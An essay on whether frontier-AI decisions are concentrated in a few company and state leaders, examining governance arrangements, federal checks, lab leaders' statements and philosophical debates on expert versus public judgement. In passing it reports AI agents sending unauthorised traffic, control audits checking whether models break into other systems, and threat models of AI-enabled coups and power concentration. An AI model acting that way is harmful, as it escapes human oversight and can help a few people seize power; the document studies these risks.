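# Concentration of Consequential AI Decisions in a Few Company and State Leaders

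## The argument and what would count as evidence

A few company executives and state officials decide how fast frontier AI advances, how much safety testing it gets and who may use it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier labs. Critics object that these executives and officials are racing one another and face weak checks. Defenders reply that small, well-informed groups judge hard questions better than the public does, and they cite crisis decision-making and expert committees.

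The dispute is about concentrated decisions, which are choices that affect very many people but that a few people can make without the consent of anyone outside their group. Setting a chatbot's values is one example. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude. The legal scholar Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that a team in San Francisco determined Claude's values, while Claude operates in dozens of countries.

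### Five premises

Set out in full, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. A few people make the consequential choices about frontier AI.
2. They act under race pressure, the incentive to move faster or take less care because a rival may get there first.
3. The checks on them are weak. A check is a person, body or rule that can block, delay, expose or punish a decision.
4. People so placed judge risk worse than they otherwise would.
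5. Wider participation or stronger checks would improve the choices.

The claim that a few people make the consequential decisions about AI is empirical, but it needs careful wording. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier AI has no single centre of control, because no organisation holds the whole chain, which runs across borders from the model through computing hardware to applications and deployment. A handful of people may still make each of the large choices along that chain.

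Whether race pressure keeps labs from slowing down is also a factual question, but lab leaders' statements about it are weaker evidence than they seem. In September 2026 the heads of the largest labs said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept these statements. A pseudonymous critic, rahulxyz (2026), doubts them in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, pointing out that the same executives signed a warning about extinction risk in 2023 and then sped up, and that labs released stronger models soon after the September statements. This behaviour fits both readings, because an executive who wants to slow down but can't would release models just as quickly as one who doesn't want to. Evidence of what labs do when a rival falls behind would help distinguish the two.

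Calling checks "weak" implies a judgement about how strong they ought to be. The factual part, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, is that independent evaluators can inspect a lab and issue warnings but cannot stop it, and that governments can regulate only within their borders. States can still act forcefully. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to give the US Department of Defense unrestricted use of Claude, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. That was a forceful check by the definition above, but another small group applied it, so a strong check is not necessarily a broadly held one.

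The premise about judgement claims that rivals and power make an executive's judgement worse than it would otherwise be, but it doesn't claim that executives have worse judgement than the public. A lab head with distorted judgement may still assess an AI risk better than a well-meaning amateur, so a defender can accept this premise and reject the next one.

The final premise combines two remedies that could be adopted separately. Rosenbacke and colleagues want stronger checks: a named person answerable for every consequential decision, a supervisor with authority to halt certain actions, and published figures comparing the time a lab takes to build a system with the time outsiders need to check it. None of these checks requires a public vote. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Abiri wants public institutions to hold the authority and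 suggests that the public help draft the principles that govern AI training. Whether either remedy would "improve" choices depends partly on values, because people who agree on all the likely consequences can still rank them differently.

Each premise needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about arguments for AI catastrophe, in which support for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. If each of the five premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. The premises are not really independent, since race pressure has more effect when checks are weak, so this calculation is only a caution.

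The argument draws on an older worry that humanity's technological power grows faster than its wisdom in using it. Leonhard (2026) repeats the biologist E. O. Wilson's phrase "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and god-like technology" in *Gerd Leonhard's Keynote on AI and the Human Future*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is deeply unclear whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Sienicki and Sienicki express the worry as a gap, G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t), where C<sub>AI</sub>(t) is what AI systems can do at time t and C<sub>control</sub>(t) is the capacity of developers, governments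 and institutions to understand and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that a widening gap does not prove control inadequate. The older worry does not by itself favour the critics, because if humanity as a whole lacks wisdom, consulting more people would not obviously help.

### Decisions, wealth and control of the future

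"Concentration" also describes wealth and market share. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) reports that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. According to a chart described in *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026), Anthropic's roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion on the day its shares began trading in November 2026. The bottom third of American households, about 45 million families, had $432 billion between them.

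Wealth can buy influence over decisions, and Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, treats its concentration as an internal threat to constitutional democracy. But having wealth is different from having the power to decide. Most of those 5,300 people presumably have no final say over whether a model is released, and an official who owns no shares may be able to stop the release.

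*Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a more extreme possibility, in which a few people can make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that today. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country receives more than a quarter of world GDP, and every company's share is below 1%. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for this outcome. AI must let a small group acquire power, the group must use that power to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

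This is worth taking seriously because AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers on whom even dictators have always depended (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025, *AI-Enabled Coups*). Most people could also lose their influence gradually, without any coordinated grab for power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how economies and states could stop needing human participation and so stop serving human interests.

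*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The post appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of the risk involves heads of government. The author gives the most weight to an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and to a democracy's leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led only by a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

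The author admits that the ranges are wide and that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the result is one person's considered opinion broken into parts. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk from these routes at only about 12 percentage points. The ranking of the routes may matter more than the total because, if the ranking is right, moving decisions from company executives to a head of government could make the worst outcome more likely.

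### The case for small groups

Defenders of concentrated decisions first point to expertise. Judging whether a training run is safe to continue requires test results, knowledge of odd behaviour in earlier versions and the engineers' sense of what their tests would miss. Few people outside the labs can interpret this information well. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want outside supervision, accept that a supervisor would depend on the lab for both access and the expertise to interpret what it saw.

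Defenders of the labs can also point to speed, since an incident involving AI agents can unfold in hours and a legislature may need months to schedule a hearing. In *The Case Against Dictatorship*, Gurri (2022) describes and opposes a more general claim, that democracies act slowly while capable dictators change policy quickly. The labs' defenders don't need a claim that strong, because every democracy already lets emergency officials and company managers act without a vote. A lab that stops to consult while its rivals carry on may also lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer.

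Some of the facts needed for a good decision are dangerous to publish, such as an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard. A secret shared by a thousand people will probably get out. The critics partly concede this point too. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the record of a decision can describe a weakness, and that a chart of who holds which power shows where to apply pressure.

Small groups can also make responsibility clearer. If one executive approves a release, everyone knows whom to blame, but nobody is responsible for the whole result if a committee, a regulator and a public consultation each approve part of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues share this concern, so they insist on the name of a person rather than a committee.

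Finally, defenders doubt that publics would do better. A citizen with one vote among millions gains almost nothing by spending weeks studying AI safety evaluations, so most people sensibly don't. People would then vote on first impressions, and organised interests that had studied the subject would steer any consultation. Defenders add that every extra veto can block a safety measure as easily as a reckless launch.

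Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to epistocracy, the distribution of political power by knowledge or competence, though one can accept most of the reasoning and stop well short of that. The main rival view is epistemic democracy, which holds that democratic procedures are justified at least partly because they tend to reach good decisions. Much of the defenders' case is factual and can be tested. Its weakest point is the inference that people who know more about AI systems are better judges of how much risk others should bear.

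### Illegitimate decisions and bad ones

Some critics would object even if the labs chose well every time, because they dispute the labs' legitimacy, meaning their right to decide on others' behalf. The radio commentator Hightower (2026), for example, asks in *Beware* when the people elected Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg, Altman and Huang to decide humanity's future.

Abiri argues that publishing an AI constitution does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs. He calls Anthropic's constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind. He considers the reply that someone has to decide and that Anthropic at least does so thoughtfully, but says it confuses transparency with legitimacy. He also credits Anthropic with resisting government pressure more forcefully than any other major AI company, but objects that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on the moral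 fortitude of one chief executive.

Even a long run of good decisions could not answer that objection, and an elected parliament can have every right to make a choice that proves disastrous. Evidence about how well small groups judge concerns the quality of decisions. It bears on legitimacy only for those who think, as epistemic democrats partly do, that good results help to justify a procedure. Abiri argues about both legitimacy and quality, since he also cites a 2023 trial in which principles from the public produced a less biased model.

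### Four kinds of error

People can make bad decisions because they have their facts wrong. They may believe a rival is ahead when it is behind, or misread their own systems. For example, OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

They may also have the facts right and the probabilities wrong, or get both right and act on values that the people affected do not share. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. More data could show that this estimate is too high or too low, but not whether the benefits of AI justify the risk. The people who would bear the risk may judge that differently from the people who build the systems. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that concentrated power probably leaves fewer value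 systems among those who shape the future, which has benefits as well as costs.

The remaining error is failing to correct a bad decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and constrain it in time to change the outcome. If a decision is irreversible, correction has to come before it is made.

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether real voters and executives meet them. For example, it can show that averaging many guesses cancels out mistakes about facts or odds if the mistakes are independent, or that a race can make even well-informed competitors less careful.

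Experiments are better suited to testing whether power or rivalry distorts judgement, especially about probabilities, because researchers can randomly assign people to conditions and compare their estimates with a known answer. But they usually involve small stakes and short sessions, so they provide little evidence about whether an organisation corrects itself over years. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to run a frontier lab, and those who rise to the top of one may have been unusual before they gained power.

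Case studies drawn from inquiries and archives can establish who knew what, who objected and what happened to the objection. They are the best source on decisions based on wrong facts and on failures to correct mistakes. But they suffer badly from selection effects, meaning that the cases studied are not a fair sample. Governments tend to hold inquiries after disasters, and a hasty decision that turned out well may leave no report. Readers also have to separate how carefully people made a decision from how it turned out, which depends partly on luck. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by whether its makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against critics. Judging by results alone rewards a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues also caution that older safeguards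 developed within single countries, for slower technologies and for risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo.

Track records compare many forecasts or decisions with what happened, which makes them the most direct test of probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. But there is no track record for a catastrophe that can happen only once, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI. Track records also can't show whether decision-makers share the values of the people affected. Finding that out requires asking those people, through a survey or a citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to mirror a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

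## Who made the main decisions about frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

Two of the critics' premises are that a few people make the consequential choices and that the checks on them are weak. Company filings, government announcements and press reports provide direct evidence about both. The table lists seven decisions from 2026.

| Decision | Who decided | Who could have stopped it | Whom they consulted | What they published |
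|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk, early 2026 | The Defense Secretary | The President, Congress or a court | Anthropic, in failed negotiations | A public declaration |
| Anthropic withdraws two models on government orders, 12 June to 1 July | The Commerce Department | The President, Congress or a court | No public comment stage | Little about the criteria |
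| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into AI companies, summer | The FTC's leadership | The President; a court could narrow its demands | No public comment stage | Nothing until 30 September |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | President Trump and executives of six companies | Any signatory, for its own part | The signatories | One page of text and a page of signatures |
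| Plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, autumn | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Each lab, for its own part; antitrust enforcers | No public comment stage | An outline of its purpose |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October | OpenAI's management | OpenAI's board | Internal investigators | A short statement |
| Anthropic lists its shares, with special votes for its founders, November | Anthropic's board and existing shareholders | Those shareholders; the securities regulator, over disclosure | Banks and prospective investors | A full prospectus |

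Only the stock market listing produced a long public document, because securities law requires a company to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. For the other six decisions, outsiders depend mostly on short statements and news reports.

### The White House Accord and the labs' own regulator

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary safety agreement. Its signatories are Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

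Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up "four layers" of controls and audits. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems. A separate internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives all their reports and makes sure that management fixes the problems.

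The Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and appoints nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

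The highest authority in this scheme is a committee of the company's own directors, so the Accord is most useful at companies whose directors can defy the chief executive. It is of little use where the chief executive controls the directors' election.

The Accord also affected what the labs may do together. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and the labs had called that law the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, with the President's approval. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes this as something like a soft antitrust waiver that the administration can withdraw whenever the companies coordinate in a way it dislikes. Weeks earlier, Trump had threatened the labs with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. The labs were therefore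 under pressure to race from the government as well as from their rivals.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they will fund. It will coordinate safety testing before release and incident reporting. The companies say they are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

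SAFA lacks the legal backing that FINRA has. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Austin points out that SAFA has no such agency overseeing it and, given the deadlock in Congress, is unlikely to get one. No federal law requires labs to join SAFA either, so a lab that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

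SAFA could still be useful. Its staff would have access and expertise that outsiders lack, and labs could learn from incidents at other labs. The government is also poorly equipped to do the job itself. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

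### What federal agencies did

The strongest evidence against the claim that checks are weak is that the US government was able to take a leading lab's best products off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

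The legal basis for this power is much less clear than its effect. An executive order that month had set up a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell a careful safety decision from a political one, and a lab cannot know in advance what would get its model approved.

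A similar problem arose earlier in the year, when the Defense Department applied a supply-chain label to Anthropic that restricted military contractors from doing business with the company. CBS News attributes the decision to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in its introduction to *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, quietly opened its inquiry into AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the Accord and disclosed the inquiry the next morning. Days later Trump appointed him to a new "Super Intelligence Force" that manages the government's relations with the companies, several of which Ferguson was investigating. Austin suspects the inquiry is partly a threat, and quotes an unnamed FTC official as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning."

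The inquiry is still a real check, because the FTC can compel companies to hand over evidence. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

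The FTC may not act as an independent check. Congress designed it to be partly independent of the President, but Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has now allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. If the President wants faster AI development, an FTC chairman who tried to slow it down could lose his job.

### Who can overrule a chief executive

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangements. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), but the buyers got little say in how executives run the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds that share, so any four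 of them can settle an ordinary shareholder vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Its purpose is to keep the company to its stated mission of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has five seats, and in late October four people filled them:

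- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees cannot order Amodei to delay a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy, so they have to work through the directors. On a full board of seven, the trust elects four directors and the founders' share normally elects three, so the trust's four could dismiss the chief executive even if the other three objected. If the trust's directors refused to act, the trustees could try to replace them.

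That power has limits. In October one of the trust's board seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the chief executive broke ties under the certificate then in force. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch reporting, a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one particular seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the question to a staff vote.

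These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from investors, but they give the public less protection from those leaders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. This gives them more protection from shareholder lawsuits if they delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but it doesn't require them to delay it. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought about $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. They could still have influence as suppliers of the chips and computing power that Anthropic can't do without.

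On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not stop staff from leaving or investors from withholding money. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem, since many of the company's employees hold valuable shares.

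When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the business's directors, although it held only about a quarter of the shares. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. At the time of the reorganisation, however, Altman and most of the other directors sat on both boards, so the Foundation added few independent overseers. OpenAI remains private, and Altman said in September 2026 that he would delay a stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

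At the other large American labs, control follows more simply from ownership. Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds a majority of its shareholder votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. Musk has a similar position at xAI, now part of his company SpaceX. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half the votes and could replace Pichai.

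Founder control is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. A founder with secure control can turn down a profitable but dangerous product without fear of losing the company, but can also ignore a board committee that wants to stop a launch. The Accord relies on such committees.

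### Dissent inside OpenAI

If directors are slow to act, employees may be the first who can raise an alarm. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Ten days earlier The New York Times had reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings.

The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the researchers had committed a "breach of trust", that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that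 evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A lab has good reasons to control sensitive information, and employees who break a sensible rule aren't whistleblowers just because they work on safety. But rules about information can also keep outside evaluators from learning what they need to know. To judge between the accounts, one would want to know what the researchers told METR, what their instructions were, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar conduct by staff who were not critics.

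The case shows that OpenAI's management could dismiss three safety specialists before any outside body had examined the dispute. Other employees will have noticed this, whatever the reason for the dismissals. The 2023 staff revolt succeeded because hundreds of people acted together and rivals wanted to hire them. A few researchers with a technical objection have much less leverage.

### What lab leaders say about their own power

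In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune (2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people were making these decisions, and gave this as one reason he supports regulation. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* adds that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety.

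In February 2026 Dario Amodei told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading these companies. Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". If Amodei is right about the randomness, one defence of concentrated decisions is weaker. The case for small groups depends on their members' knowledge and judgement, and luck in founding a fast-growing company selects for neither. Some selection does take place, though, since Amodei had directed research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

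Altman has defended OpenAI's decision to have less strict safeguards than Anthropic, saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade-off. Whether to accept it is a question of values, which more technical knowledge would not settle.

These statements are good evidence that a few people make the decisions, since the speakers know how their companies work and gain little by admitting that nobody chose them. They are weaker evidence of the speakers' motives. Critics say Amodei exaggerates the risks to improve Anthropic's reputation. He replies that warning about them is not in the company's commercial interest. He said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* in September 2026.

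Two months later Anthropic went public with a class of shares that secured its founders' voting majority. That is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with his discomfort about concentrated power. The founders left most board seats to the trust, and giving up their votes would have shifted power to stock market investors, who mainly want the company to grow.

### Decisions in China

China's government has firmer control over its AI companies than Washington has over American ones, but many people besides Xi Jinping help shape its rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the process as a funnel. Real-world problems prompt calls for a rule, and the ideology of Xi and the Communist Party limits the acceptable answers. Scholars, think tanks and companies argue over the details, and party and state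 bureaucracies then write the text. The stages overlap and do not always come in that order.

The rules for generative AI show how much such arguments can change a policy. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft that required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Chinese scholars and companies objected that nobody could guarantee this. The final version, which the regulator and six other government bodies issued that July, required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data's quality, and it exempted systems that they don't offer to the public. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

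Beijing is extending this supervision abroad. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Until it issues a final list, companies must register exports of those technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

Chinese regulators listen to experts and can block a lab's public releases. But no election, opposition party or independent court can overrule the party leadership, which controls those regulators. The leadership's reasons for backing a particular lab or technology are also much harder to discover than the text of a regulation.

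### Outsiders who changed the outcome

People outside the labs and the federal executive have changed some decisions. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the nonprofit. The terms they later negotiated included the safety committee's power to halt a release. Both attorneys general are elected, so in this case officials who answered to voters changed who controls a frontier lab.

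Legislatures have also acted, mostly in the states. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. California then passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing certain whistleblowers. Kornbluh describes bills in Congress that would require the largest developers to keep a working off switch, require testers assigned by the government to check models before release, or ban AI systems that improve themselves. None of these had become law by the end of November 2026. The testing bill would end the labs' power to choose who tests their models.

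Courts have intervened in disputes over money and data. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that copyright law did not permit Anthropic to keep a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Customers have won smaller concessions. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, strong complaints from users led the company to restore GPT-4o for subscribers within days.

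These examples show that people outside the inner circle can matter, though the examples differ in importance. An old chatbot's return affects its users, whereas the attorneys general changed a structure that may one day determine whether a dangerous model is released. Investors and employees do not always push for caution. At OpenAI in 2023, they reversed the decision of a board whose duty was to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit.

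### How concentrated each kind of decision is

Decisions about training and internal use are the most concentrated. A lab's senior managers decide when to start a large training run, how much risk to accept during it and when staff may begin using the model. Outsiders may not know the model exists at this stage. The board can intervene, but at Meta and xAI one person has enough votes to choose its members.

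Decisions about a model's values and rules of behaviour are nearly as concentrated. Customers have some choice, because they can complain about what they see and competitors can offer something different, but people affected by someone else's use of a model do not have this choice.

Before June 2026, a lab could usually release a model when it wanted to. Since then, the lab's leaders and a few federal officials have each had the power to stop a major release in the United States. Adding a second small group is an improvement if the two groups disagree for good reasons, but it gives less protection when the officials also want speed or use their power to settle a political quarrel.

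Industry-wide rules involve the most people, because Congress, state governments and courts all take part. They also take the longest to make, and this leaves room for substitutes such as the Accord, which needed only seven signatures.

On this evidence, the critics' first premise is right about training and model behaviour and largely right about release, but too strong for copyright, state regulation and OpenAI's legal structure. The premise that checks are weak needs more revision, because the federal government has powerful checks and used them in 2026. Their weakness is that they depend heavily on the discretion of a few officials, with no published standard for when those officials should step in.

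## Theoretical arguments over whether experts or publics judge better

Small groups' control over AI training and release would be easier to defend if they judged such matters better than a wider public could. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether a knowledgeable few decide better than the many, and about whether knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. Some use probability theory and computer simulation to address the first question.

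### Brennan's right to a competent decision

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) bases his case for epistocracy on three imaginary juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway, the second convicts because of conspiracy theories, and the third convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant would have no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even a correct one, because of how the jurors reached it.

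He generalises this into a "competence principle", under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The principle applies to each decision separately, so a jury's good work in other trials doesn't excuse one careless verdict.

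Brennan compares voters to jurors. They choose the people who run the state, and everyone has to obey the result, including children and those who voted the other way. He cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who found that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, and Andrew Healy, who found that they punish incumbents for bad weather. Scott Althaus estimated that Americans would have systematically different preferences if they were fully informed but otherwise the same. Like the labs' defenders, Brennan blames voters' ignorance on how little a single vote can achieve.

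These errors matter because they are systematic. If 98% of a very large electorate chose between two candidates at random, their votes would roughly cancel out and the informed 2% would decide the election. Theorists call this the miracle of aggregation. It fails when the uninformed lean toward the same candidate, because even a small lean among the 98% can outweigh the informed 2%.

Brennan's remedy is to give voters an exam, like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. He expects parties and interest groups to try to capture the exam, admits that nobody knows whether it would produce better government, and suggests trying it first in one American state.

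The competence principle is less helpful to AI executives than it first appears. American courts remove jurors for bias as well as incompetence, and an executive whose shares rise when a model is released has an obvious source of bias. The principle also concerns decisions backed by force, whereas a lab that releases a model forces nobody to use it. But Brennan bases the principle partly on people's right not to face undue risk from others' negligence, and that right covers bystanders to a dangerous release.

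### Estlund on experts and bosses

David Estlund accepts much of this but still defends universal suffrage. He breaks the usual case for epistocracy into three claims, which Brennan sets out: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know more of those answers than others, and their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two but rejects the inference from knowledge to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a nutritionist may know exactly what you should eat, but that knowledge does not give them the right to force you to eat it.

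Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. Most people never consented to the government that rules them, so its authority needs another basis, and he argues that expertise cannot be that basis. The doctor comparison also fits AI labs poorly, because people harmed by someone else's use of a model never consented to it.

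Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He argues that a patient can refuse an incompetent surgeon without letting the best surgeon operate by force.

Estlund's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a way of distributing power must be acceptable from every "qualified" (roughly, every reasonable) point of view. Reasonable people agree that some voters are incompetent but disagree about where to draw the line. They may also suspect that those who pass a knowledge test share a hidden bias that outweighs their knowledge. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applies this objection to the idea of giving economists or graduates more say. He only has to show that a citizen could reasonably doubt them, not that they are biased.

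Many of the people who know most about frontier AI models chose to work for the companies that build them, and those who thought the risk unacceptable may have stayed away. One citizen might think that only someone who has built such a model can judge its safety, while another might distrust that person's judgment because they helped build it.

Brennan answers that voting ages also fail Estlund's test. A voting age of 18 excludes some competent 17-year-olds, and few people consider that a grave injustice. *Estlund on Epistocracy* partly agrees with Brennan, arguing that the objection does not block every form of epistocracy.

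*Authority and Expertise* proposes a reply to epistocrats that does not depend on what reasonable people would accept. Experts' authority makes sense when obeying them corrects for our own unreliability, so it fails if obeying them exposes us to very similar problems. If wishful thinking makes citizens poor judges of AI, they gain little by deferring to executives who are just as prone to it.

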